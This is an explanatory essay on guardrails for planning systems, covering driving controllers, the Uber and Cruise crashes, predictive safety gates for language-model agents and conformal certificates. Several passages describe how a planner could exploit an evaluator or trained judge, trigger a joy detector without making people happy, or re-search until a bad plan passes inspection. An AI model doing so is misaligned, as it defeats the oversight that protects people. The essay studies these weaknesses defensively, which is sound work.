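*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more hopeful view of planners because their plans are explicit, so developers can inspect them and block any that lead to a catastrophic state. This is an advantage over a network that outputs actions directly. But if the planner searches again after every rejection, the search ends only when a plan passes inspection, and each new attempt is another chance for a bad plan to pass. Stopping after the first few rejections would avoid most of this risk, provided that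 the machine can stop safely.

### What the guardrails should say

All of this assumes that somebody has decided what the evaluator should measure. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposes hard-wired drives, including one that rewards the machine for perceiving joy in nearby people, as a source of empathy. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay on the "unsolved technical alignment problem" in LeCun's design, argues that nobody knows which hard-wired costs would give a capable machine acceptable motives. With the joy drive, for example, the machine would choose actions whose predicted results trigger a joy detector, and there may be easier ways to trigger it than making people happy.

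The LessWrong post notes that LeCun leaves the guardrail terms unspecified. One commenter objects that his paper mentions neither the difficulty of specifying rewards nor the possibility of learning human preferences. Another asks how a fixed rule could reliably refer to "humans" inside a world model whose internal states keep shifting as it learns. This second objection matters because LeCun requires guardrails to be immutable. A guardrail takes the encoder's list of numbers as input, so if further training changes what those numbers mean, a frozen guardrail may start to measure something else.

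Other commenters are less pessimistic. One points out that designers choose the drives, the training data and the environment, and says it is too early to call the problem impossible. Another defends LeCun's preference for improving safety through testing and revision rather than trying to solve the problem in advance. That approach suits mistakes that show up in tests and do little damage there.

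The objection is also weaker against narrow rules than against broad values. An engineer can limit the force with which an arm may touch a person, measure it with a sensor and test it in thousands of staged encounters. "Don't run people over" is harder, because it needs a reliable detector of people and a prediction of where they will go. There is no agreed way to measure subservience or empathy. Developers could learn such things from human preferences, as Kazantzidis and colleagues do for driving, but the guardrail would then be a trained judge, and a planner could exploit its mistakes too.

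## From the chosen plan to the action: vehicles and language-model agents

Other software usually carries out a planner's choice. In a self-driving car, the planner picks a path, and a separate controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an agent built on a language model, a predictor may flag an action as risky, but the agent still has to act on the warning. A good prediction doesn't prevent harm if the controller or the agent gets this last step wrong.

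### One plan, two controllers

WoTE, a planner for self-driving cars, scores 256 candidate paths with a learned world model and a reward network. Each path is only a list of positions and headings, so the world model has to learn from its training data how a car actually moves when its controller receives that path.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Are Not Executions*, kept the planner and the world model fixed and changed the controller. Some simulated controllers steered late, and others accelerated hard or gently. They used the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores driving from 0 to 100 based on collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress and time to collision. Human drivers score 94.8. WoTE averaged 87.98 with ten controllers that were not used to train the correction described below.

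One remedy is to predict the path the new controller will drive and give the world model that path instead of the plan, but this raised the average score by only 0.048 points. In a separate test, Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the exact executed paths from the simulator. This made the paths geometrically correct but hardly improved the ranking of the candidates.

They attribute this to how the world model learned to use its input. Suppose the controller in the training data covered 90% of the planned distance and the new one covers 80%. For a plan of 20 metres, the car will travel 16 metres, but the world model will predict 18. If engineers feed in the true 16 metres, the model treats that number as a planned distance and predicts 90% of it, or 14.4 metres. The error is nearly as large as before, but in the opposite direction. This explanation fits the results, though the model may also predict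 poorly from executed paths because they look unlike the plans it was trained on.

Their own method, ExecutionBridge, leaves the plan alone and corrects the imagined future. One small network reads pairs of planned and executed paths from the new controller and summarises them as a list of numbers, e. For each candidate, a second network uses e to propose a change u to ξ, the part of the imagined state that describes the car itself. The change it applies is

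$$
\Delta\xi = g\,u\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{0.2\,\lVert\xi\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\right\},
$$

where g is a learned factor between 0 and 1. The change can never exceed a fifth of the size of ξ. The original reward network then scores the corrected future. As few as 64 pairs of paths worked as well as 1,024.

The table gives average driving scores over the ten controllers. The difficult scenes are those in which the original planner scored below 80.

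| Method | All scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 87.98 | 32.0 |
| Predicted executed path replaces the plan | 88.02 | 36.5 |
| Correction without controller information | 88.07 | 35.2 |
| Controller information adjusts only the final scores | 88.18 | 40.3 |
| ExecutionBridge | 88.59 | 46.1 |

Replacing the plan probably lowered scores in the easier scenes. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, and under the standard NAVSIM setting, the plans WoTE chose left that area in about 3.2% of scenes. At least that share of scenes should therefore count as difficult. A gain of 4.5 points on them would raise the overall average by about 0.14 points, but the average rose by only a third of that.

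The large gains on difficult scenes should also be discounted somewhat, because these are the scenes where the original planner chose badly and almost any change to its choices is likely to help. Even the correction that used no information about the controller gained 3.2 points.

Under the standard setting, ExecutionBridge raised WoTE's score from 88.2 to 88.8 and the scores of two other planners by 0.4 and 0.3. WoTE's collision subscore stayed at 98.5, while its subscore for staying on the drivable area rose from 96.8 to 97.3. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a real car would crash. But they show that a planner's choices can get worse when engineers replace a component that neither the planner nor its world model represents.

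A hard guardrail of the kind LeCun proposes has the same weakness. Suppose a rule requires one metre of clearance from cyclists and the chosen path leaves 1.1 metres. If the controller cuts the corner by 20 centimetres, the car breaks a rule that its plan satisfied.

Other driving researchers describe the same gap and address it at different stages. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can score well against recorded human driving even if a controller can't follow its intermediate points. Its method, which won a closed-loop driving competition, keeps the end of the plan and smooths the route to it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also leaves the planner unchanged, but checks whether the refined path is feasible and can intervene while the car is driving. *Beyond Planning* (2026)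 instead includes a model of the actuators and the vehicle in training, so the loss depends on how the car responds as well as on the path it was given.

### Two crashes

Crash investigations provide a second kind of evidence, because they use cars' own recordings to reconstruct what the cars did. No public evidence shows that either of the two cars below planned with a learned world model of the kind discussed here. The Uber car predicted each object's path from the object's class, assumed goal and recent movement. Cruise used a learned model to predict how other road users would move, but the published description of its planner is heavily redacted.

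On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

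The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the human operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

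Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking this hard from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been between 30 and 35 mph. Both limits and the delay applied after the software predicted a collision, so a better prediction at that moment would not have removed any of them.

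An earlier correct prediction would have left time for gentle braking, so the delay was only part of the failure. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a crash, and to keep an object's movement history when its class changes.

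The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which traces this second movement to the software misclassifying the collision. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to classify its position as unacceptable. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023)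 covers 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car where it was.

Here the car carried out the manoeuvre it had chosen, but the choice was wrong because the car's representation of the scene was wrong. A guardrail against moving while a person is under the car would not have helped, since the software had no record of a person there. The manoeuvre was a safety measure, meant to bring the car to a stable stop out of traffic. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should wait for a human to check before it moves again.

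Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before the collision. By his reading of Exponent's data, the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. In its summary, however, Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable.

Investigators can use recordings like these to establish what a deployed car did, step by step, and which rule or error led to it. Because they study cars that have crashed, their findings don't show how common such failures are. Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal.

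### Predicting what a tool call will do

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, clicking on web pages and running commands. Many developers add a guardrail that inspects each proposed action, but an action can look harmless and cause damage later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades Python across a whole computer to get one project running. The project works, but system services that relied on the old version break.

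SafePred uses a second language model as the world model. This model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps, the current plan and a list of safety policies. It writes a short prediction of what will change on the screen and a longer-term prediction of how the action will affect the task. It also lists the policies that the action would break. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score, and the agent may carry out the action only if the score is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise, the agent receives the prediction as feedback, revises its plan and proposes another action.

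Chen and colleagues make the longer-term prediction in a single judgement rather than by simulating many steps, because errors accumulate and an attacker may change the page at any point. In their experiments, the agent proposed one action at a time, so SafePred worked as a filter. The agent never had thousands of candidates from which it could pick an overrated one, though proposing repeatedly after a rejection amounts to a small search.

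With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent broke no policy, whether or not it finished the task, from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On WASP, which tests web agents against hidden malicious instructions, that share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The share of tasks completed also rose. A guardrail that checked only the current step reached about 93% on both benchmarks, so prediction added 6 points or less.

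There is less evidence about delayed harm. For the 44 tasks with long-term risks, the percentages correspond to 41 compliant tasks without a guardrail and 44 with SafePred. All 44 were also compliant when general safety warnings were added to the agent's prompt, but the agent then completed only one task.

An accurate predictor may be of little use to an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes and moving a robot arm. Most models did worse on average with the copy than without it, with the GPT-5 family the only exception. Some agents rarely used the copy, while others misread its results or ignored them in favour of their own reasoning.

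### Three ways of using a prediction

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements with four newer models. In the first, the agent has no external predictions. In the second, it can consult a predictor but may ignore the answer. In the third, a gate modelled on SafePred checks eligible actions, blocks those it rates as too risky and asks for a revision. The same language model served as both agent and predictor.

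The two benchmarks used are HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work with rules about permissions and private data, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household tasks with hazards such as water near electricity. In the table, "safe success" is the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark confirmed that it had done so safely. All figures run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

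| Model | Predictions | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: success | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| | gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | none | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
| | gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
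| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
| | gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

In the office tasks, the gate improved all four models' safety by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, safe success rose only for Gemini. Optional predictions had no consistent effect on safety in either setting.

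GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. The content of the predictions can't have caused that drop, so the household figures also vary for other reasons. Differences of a few points in the last column are therefore weak evidence, though Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is stronger evidence.

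When agents did consult the predictor in the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten. The change made an unsafe action safe in at most 20% of the cases that Zhao, Liu and colleagues counted, and never did so for GPT-5.6-Terra.

The gate also raised average token use in office tasks from about 135,000 tokens without predictions to about 850,000, a factor of 6.31. In household tasks the factor was 3.15. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise identifies the overhead of look-ahead by language models as a weakness of existing guardrails. A company may decide to check only some actions to limit this overhead, and the gate offers no protection against the actions it doesn't check.

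### Forecasts further ahead

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the predictions separately by giving seven models the first part of a recorded run and the agent's next action. The models had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in office tasks and up to three in household tasks.

When the models predicted further ahead, their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high, but they caught a smaller share of the real violations. In several cases, that share dropped sharply after the first action. Accuracy can stay high despite missed violations because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate and catches no violations. One exception to the decline was Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments, which caught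 a fairly steady share when it predicted the later risk directly.

In one respect, this test is harder than the one an MPC planner faces. The planner specifies every action in its rollout, but these models also had to predict what the agent would do next. Some of their long-range errors may therefore come from mispredicting the agent's choices rather than the consequences of a known action. A guardrail that checks one action at a time has the same problem, since the agent hasn't yet chosen its later actions.

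### Whether the prediction guides the action

If a gate improves safety because the agent understands the predicted danger, spoiling the prediction should remove the improvement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues spoiled the prediction in several ways in the office tasks. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback from the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
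| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a test run of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In one version, unrelated text replaced the explanation and advice, so the agent might receive a remark about the folders in its workspace instead of a warning about private data. Safety still improved, which shows that the agent can be safer without a meaningful explanation. But this version kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the result doesn't show that the gate works equally well without a meaningful prediction.

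Reversing the judgement is a more drastic test, because the gate then favours actions that the predictor rates as risky and blocks those it rates as safe. With this reversal, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. The high safety score probably reflects how little the agent did. An agent that takes few actions has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

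For the last row, Zhao, Liu and colleagues replaced each prediction with the actual result of running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, and checked that result against the available rules. Qwen and GLM were no safer than with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in their runs. Gemini improved from 72.2 to 82.4, so accurate feedback can help some agents considerably. But testing one action can't rule out harm from the next, and the test covers only the rules that the checker can test.

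The recorded runs show two ways this can go wrong. In one office task, an agent with the option of consulting a predictor did so before filing a compliance report it had prepared. The predictor flagged no violation and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still described the strip as live, but this time the risk score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

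These benchmarks can show how a particular model responds to a warning, because researchers can repeat a task and change only the feedback. They can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, where the tasks differ and permission limits or human approval may add protection. The threshold of 0.7 also doesn't correspond to any known probability of harm, which a certified gate would have to provide.

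## Certificates for a single decision

A certified gate lets the agent act on a prediction only when the predicted benefit is larger than a bound on the prediction's error. Otherwise, the agent keeps to a default behaviour or gathers more evidence. This bound replaces an arbitrary risk threshold, and its failure rate is known under stated assumptions.

### From past errors to a bound

Suppose the world model of a robot arm predicts how close the gripper will come to a person's hand. An engineer carries out 19 plans, measures the real distance each time and records how many centimetres the model overestimated it by. The two largest errors are 3.2 and 4.1 centimetres. The engineer takes the 18th smallest error, 3.2 centimetres, as the bound.

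If a 20th plan comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The error exceeds the bound only if it ranks in the top two, a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The planner can therefore require a predicted distance of at least 8.2 centimetres to keep the gripper 5 centimetres away.

This method is split conformal prediction. In the general form given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the engineer has errors from n calibration cases and chooses an acceptable failure probability α. The bound is the k-th smallest error, where

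$$
k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,\qquad P\bigl(e_{\text{new}}>e_{(k)}\bigr)\le\alpha .
$$

If k is larger than n, there is no finite bound. A finite bound with a 1% failure probability therefore requires at least 99 calibration cases, and one with a 0.1% failure probability requires at least 999.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the bound holds however bad the world model is. A bad model produces large errors, which make the bound too wide to be useful. The bound also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. A new camera, a new kind of cup or a more crowded table can break this assumption. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee of 1 − α − η for some data that are not exchangeable,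 where the penalty η must be small for the guarantee to be useful.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets and new cases, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). If nobody is near the table in 90% of cases, a bound with α = 10% could hold in all of those cases and fail every time a person reaches across the table.

A planner can break exchangeability by choosing the plan with the best prediction. Suppose the engineer calibrated the bound on randomly chosen plans, and the planner then compares 20 plans with the same true distance and picks the one with the largest predicted distance. That is the plan with the largest overestimate. If the errors are independent and each has a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, the chosen plan's error exceeds it 88% of the time.

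The engineer can avoid this by calibrating on plans that the planner chose with the same search and the same model, but must recalibrate whenever either changes. If the planner searches again after each rejection, the plan that finally passes also comes from a different population than the calibration plans.

### Acting only on a certified advantage

Zhu and colleagues apply conformal prediction to comparisons between two behaviours. Their method, Dual-Frontier, starts from a reference policy that the agent would otherwise follow and a candidate that the world model suggests instead. The agent switches to the candidate only if

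$$
T=S-B-\xi>0 .
$$

S is the candidate's predicted advantage, averaged over several runs of the world model. ξ allows for random variation in those runs, and B bounds how far the model's comparison is from the real one.

To calculate B, developers fit a score u(x) that estimates how wrong the model will be on request x. On separate calibration requests, they record how much the real error exceeds this estimate and set q to the k-th smallest excess. The bound is B(x) = u(x) + q, or zero if that sum is negative. It is wider for requests that look difficult, and its coverage does not depend on u being accurate.

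Suppose S is 0.5, ξ is 0.1 and q is 0.1. If u is 0.2 for a request, T is 0.1 and the agent switches to the candidate. If u is 0.35, T is −0.05 and the agent keeps the reference policy. The candidate may still be better in that case, so Zhu and colleagues treat that result as a reason to collect more evidence.

If ξ fails with probability at most δ, the chance that the agent switches to a candidate that is no better than the reference is at most α + δ. This probability is over all requests, including those where the agent doesn't switch. If the agent switches in a share p of requests, up to (α + δ)/p of the switches could be mistakes. For example, if α + δ = 5% and p = 10%, up to half of the switches could be mistakes.

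Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a World Model Move?*, certify the cases in which the model is used. They sort cases into G groups before calibration and measure the average gain Z̄ over leaving the current state unchanged. They then use the model's proposal only in groups where

$$
\bar Z-L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(G/\delta)}{n_g}}>0 ,
$$

where L is the largest possible loss and n_g is the number of calibration cases in the group. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted group has a positive average gain. The calibration cases must be independent draws from the population on which the system will run, and developers must fix the groups and proposals beforehand. A group with a positive average can still contain many cases where the proposal does harm.

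The experiments tested predictions, so "moving" meant predicting a change instead of no change. On 28,684 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the method accepted the proposal for 14.0% of series. Its average loss was 0.588, compared with 0.599 for never moving and 0.621 for always moving. In a simulated maze, the method's caution led to a higher loss, 0.122 compared with 0.094 for always using the model's proposal.

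### Replanning and the certified plan

Zhu and colleagues' basic certificate compares two complete behaviours, but an MPC planner may never follow the certified behaviour because it replans along the way.

In the example of the prize that grows by 1 at every step, suppose the reference policy is to collect it immediately. At step 1, the plan to wait four times and then collect 5 earns 4 more than the reference. With an exact model, B and ξ are zero, so the agent may adopt the plan. If the agent replans after each wait, a new plan to wait four more times always beats collecting immediately, so it never collects the prize even though every certificate is correct.

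Their closed-loop theorem therefore uses a different comparison. At each state, the candidate is to take one new action and then follow the reference policy until the end of the run. Let V⁰ₜ(s) be the reference policy's expected return from state s at step t. When the certified margin Tₜ is positive, the agent takes the new action, and on average

$$
\mathbb E\bigl[r_t+V^0_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\bigr]\;\ge\;V^0_t(s_t)+T_t .
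$$

When the margin is not positive, the agent takes the reference action, and the two sides are equal without Tₜ. Adding up these relations over the run cancels all the intermediate values, which leaves

$$
J_{\text{gated}}-J_{\text{reference}}\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E\bigl[g_t\,T_t\bigr]\;\ge\;0 ,
$$

where gₜ is 1 if the agent takes the new action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prize disappears after step 20. Before then, waiting once and collecting at the next step always earns 1 more than collecting now. At step 20 waiting earns nothing, so the agent collects the prize and earns 20. This is 19 more than the reference policy earns, which equals the sum of the 19 margins. The theorem requires a deadline because without one, an agent following the same rule could wait forever.

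The theorem also requires the error bounds to hold at every state the agent could reach. Bounds from the simulation lemma are widest at the start of a run, when the most steps remain. If the planner stops its rollouts early and uses a learned value function for the rest, the bound must also include that function's error. If the function overestimated returns as badly as some of TD-MPC2's networks did, the agent would almost never depart from the reference.

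The theorem guarantees an improvement in average return, so a particular run can still go worse than under the reference policy. It also does not show that the reference policy is safe.

In a very small world, engineers can obtain bounds for every state by trying every action there repeatedly. For D states, m combinations of state and action, and n trials of each combination, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α the measured transition probabilities are all within

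$$
a_n=\sqrt{\frac{D\ln 2+\ln(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}
$$

of the real ones, in total variation. Because this covers all actions at once, a planner may search as hard as it likes afterwards without voiding the bound. But for 16 states and four actions, reaching an error of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 98,000 trials per combination, or 6.3 million in total.

In simulated worlds of that size, accepting every candidate with a positive predicted advantage was harmful in 5.10% of requests. Comparing the advantage with the possible error reduced this to 0.30%. When little evidence was available, the strict certificate sometimes accepted no candidates.

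### The gate in tool use

Zhu and colleagues also tested their rule on language-model agents that call software functions. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B, proposed a call. Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained to simulate agents' environments, then proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. The researchers used 20% of the requests for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly on three benchmarks.

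| Rule for accepting a revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (agent alone) | 69.12 | 64.96 | 56.29 |
| Always | 22.50 | 66.73 | 63.21 |
| When the world model is confident | 35.12 | 88.58 | 82.39 |
| When its repeated answers agree | 46.38 | 97.24 | 96.54 |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.12 | 98.62 | 98.11 |

On BFCL v4 requests, the agent lost two-thirds of its successes when it always followed the world model, while accepting revisions selectively raised its success rate by 9 percentage points. Dual-Frontier accepted a revision in 55.6% of those requests. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the gain was smaller, from 76.38% to 79.38%.

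However, some of the figures are inconsistent. The confidence rule accepted 99.5% of revisions on BFCL v4, and Zhu and colleagues say that all the rules considered the same revisions. The confidence rule's results should therefore be within half a percentage point of the results from always accepting, but the table shows a difference of 12.6 points. This makes the comparison weaker evidence for the gate than the size of the gains suggests.

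The conformal bound in these tests covers new requests that are exchangeable with the calibration requests. A different agent, a new set of tools or an updated world model would require new calibration. The bound applies to the benchmark's score for a function call, so the certificate does not cover any harm that the score leaves out.

### Model error multiplied by support

Kim and colleagues developed the certificate mentioned earlier as an alternative to judging video quality. It is part of a method called CURE, and developers can compute it from recorded data without carrying out the actions a planner rejected. It compares the planner π with the simple policy of always taking one fixed action b:

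$$
\text{Cert}_b=\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\hat u_\pi(x)-\hat u(x,b)\bigr]}_{\text{predicted gain over } b}-\;\hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b-\hat\alpha_\pi\rVert .
$$

Here û is the predicted value of an action and ε̂ is the typical size of the model's error on the data. Kim and colleagues leave out any error that is the same for all actions, because it can't change which action is chosen. The weight α̂ is the ratio of how often a policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the recorded data.

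The product comes from rewriting the error in the comparison as an average over the recorded data. Each recorded error counts in proportion to the difference between the two weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed the typical error times the typical difference in weights.

An example with two actions shows the effect of support. If the planner always takes an action that makes up a share p of the data, and b is the other action, the weight term is

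$$
\sqrt{\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}} .
$$

For shares of 25%, 5% and 0.5%, this factor is 2.3, 4.6 and 14.2. With a typical error of 0.05, the planner's predicted gain has to exceed 0.12, 0.23 and 0.71. A rare action may therefore fail even when its predicted gain is larger than that of a common action that passes.

Kim and colleagues certify a model if Cert_b is above −τ for every fixed action b, where τ is a small tolerance. Then, with high probability, no fixed action beats the planner by more than τ on average. A policy that chooses the best action for each scene could still do much better.

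A second version bounds the regret in a single scene, but only relative to actions with enough support. It also uses the model's average error, which can understate the error in an unusual scene.

Kim and colleagues tested the single-scene version on simulated Language-Table, where a robot pushes blocks on a table. The certificate accepted 22% of decisions. On the scale where a random action averages 1, the accepted decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a block, the averages were 0.07 and 0.38. With CogVideoX-2B, a larger pretrained video generator, they were 0.016 and 0.245.

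Part of this separation comes from differences in the training data. The certificate accepted 37% of decisions when a quarter of the training clips departed from a default action, but only 4% when one clip in 200 did. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 overall and −0.40 within any one trained model, so the certificate still distinguishes good decisions from bad ones made with the same model, though less sharply.

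An average regret of 0.06 still allows occasional bad decisions, and regret measures lost performance rather than harm. The proof assumes that the recorded clips are independent and come from the scenes the planner will face. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the recorded action and its outcome. For example, if a human operator pushed gently only when a cup looked fragile, and the camera couldn't show the fragility, the data would make gentle pushes look more dangerous than they are.

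Each plan in these experiments is a single action lasting for the whole video, so the certificate does not cover an agent that replans partway through. The method also can't certify actions missing from the data. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly limits its "scoped" audit, which certifies predictions only for transitions that someone can check in a trusted testbed.

### Safe in every possible world

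An agent may predict the effect of an action correctly and still do harm because it is wrong about the present situation. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to delete temporary files and then email someone to confirm the job is done. According to the agent's stored notes, the folder is disposable and the recipient is approved, but both notes may be out of date.

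The agent considers three possible worlds. In the first, both notes are still correct. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would do damage. In the third, someone has planted or replaced the recipient's address, so sending the email would be unsafe. SafeCommit permits an action only if it is safe in every world that the evidence has not ruled out. While all three remain possible, the agent may not delete the files or send the email.

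The agent can first run a harmless check to try to rule out the worlds that block an action. Checking who owns the folder can rule out the second world, and looking up the recipient can rule out the third. If the uncertainty remains, it waits, asks a person or gives up.

The agent uses conformal prediction to decide which worlds to keep. A scoring rule measures how poorly each world fits the evidence, such as the age and source of a note or the output of a tool. Developers calculate this score for the true world in a set of past cases and use the conformal bound on those scores as the threshold for keeping a world. In a new case, the agent then keeps the true world with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, every permitted action is safe, so the agent takes an unsafe action with probability at most α.

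Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six worlds per case, three possible actions and checks that always gave the right answer. They set α to 5%. All figures are percentages of cases.

| Rule | Unsafe action | Task completed | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported world | 41.2 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5 | 44.7 | 52.8 |
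| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0 |

Without checks, SafeCommit was safe largely because it acted in only 47.2% of cases. About 5.3% of its actions were unsafe. This is slightly above α but doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits unsafe actions as a share of all cases. Targeted checks recovered nearly all of the lost usefulness.

The true world may also be missing from the list. If the agent fails to propose it with probability β, the bound on unsafe actions rises to α + β. When Akewar and Ranjan removed the true world from the list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. Better calibration can't correct this, because a wrong action may look right in every remaining world. For the arm at the table, a list of worlds that differ only in the cup's weight would not protect a person reaching across.

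A separate rule, the safety map, determines which actions are safe in each world. If it wrongly marks an action as safe, the certificate fails even when the true world is on the list.

The guarantee can also fail without warning when there are too few calibration cases. When standard conformal prediction gives no finite bound, SafeCommit uses the largest calibration score instead. With 19 cases and a target miss rate of 1%, the true world could then be missing from the prediction set 5% of the time.

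The bound covers only one commitment. For a longer task, Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the commitments. Dividing a 5% budget equally among 50 commitments leaves 0.1% for each, so the calibration set needs at least 999 cases.

### A bound on the probability of harm

SafeCommit gives every retained world the same power to block an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead weight theories of how the world works by plausibility. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the correct member. Using the committee's highest harm estimate would avoid this, since it can never be lower than the correct member's, but it would give implausible members too much influence.

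Bayes' rule assigns each theory τ a posterior probability P(τ | D) based on its prior probability and how well it predicted the data D. Suppose three theories remain for a proposed movement of the arm.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.87%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the movement. Bengio and colleagues instead use the prediction of the "cautious" theory

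$$
\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D),
$$

where x is the situation and the proposed action. Here that is theory C. Its estimate of 60% becomes the bound, and the guardrail blocks the movement.

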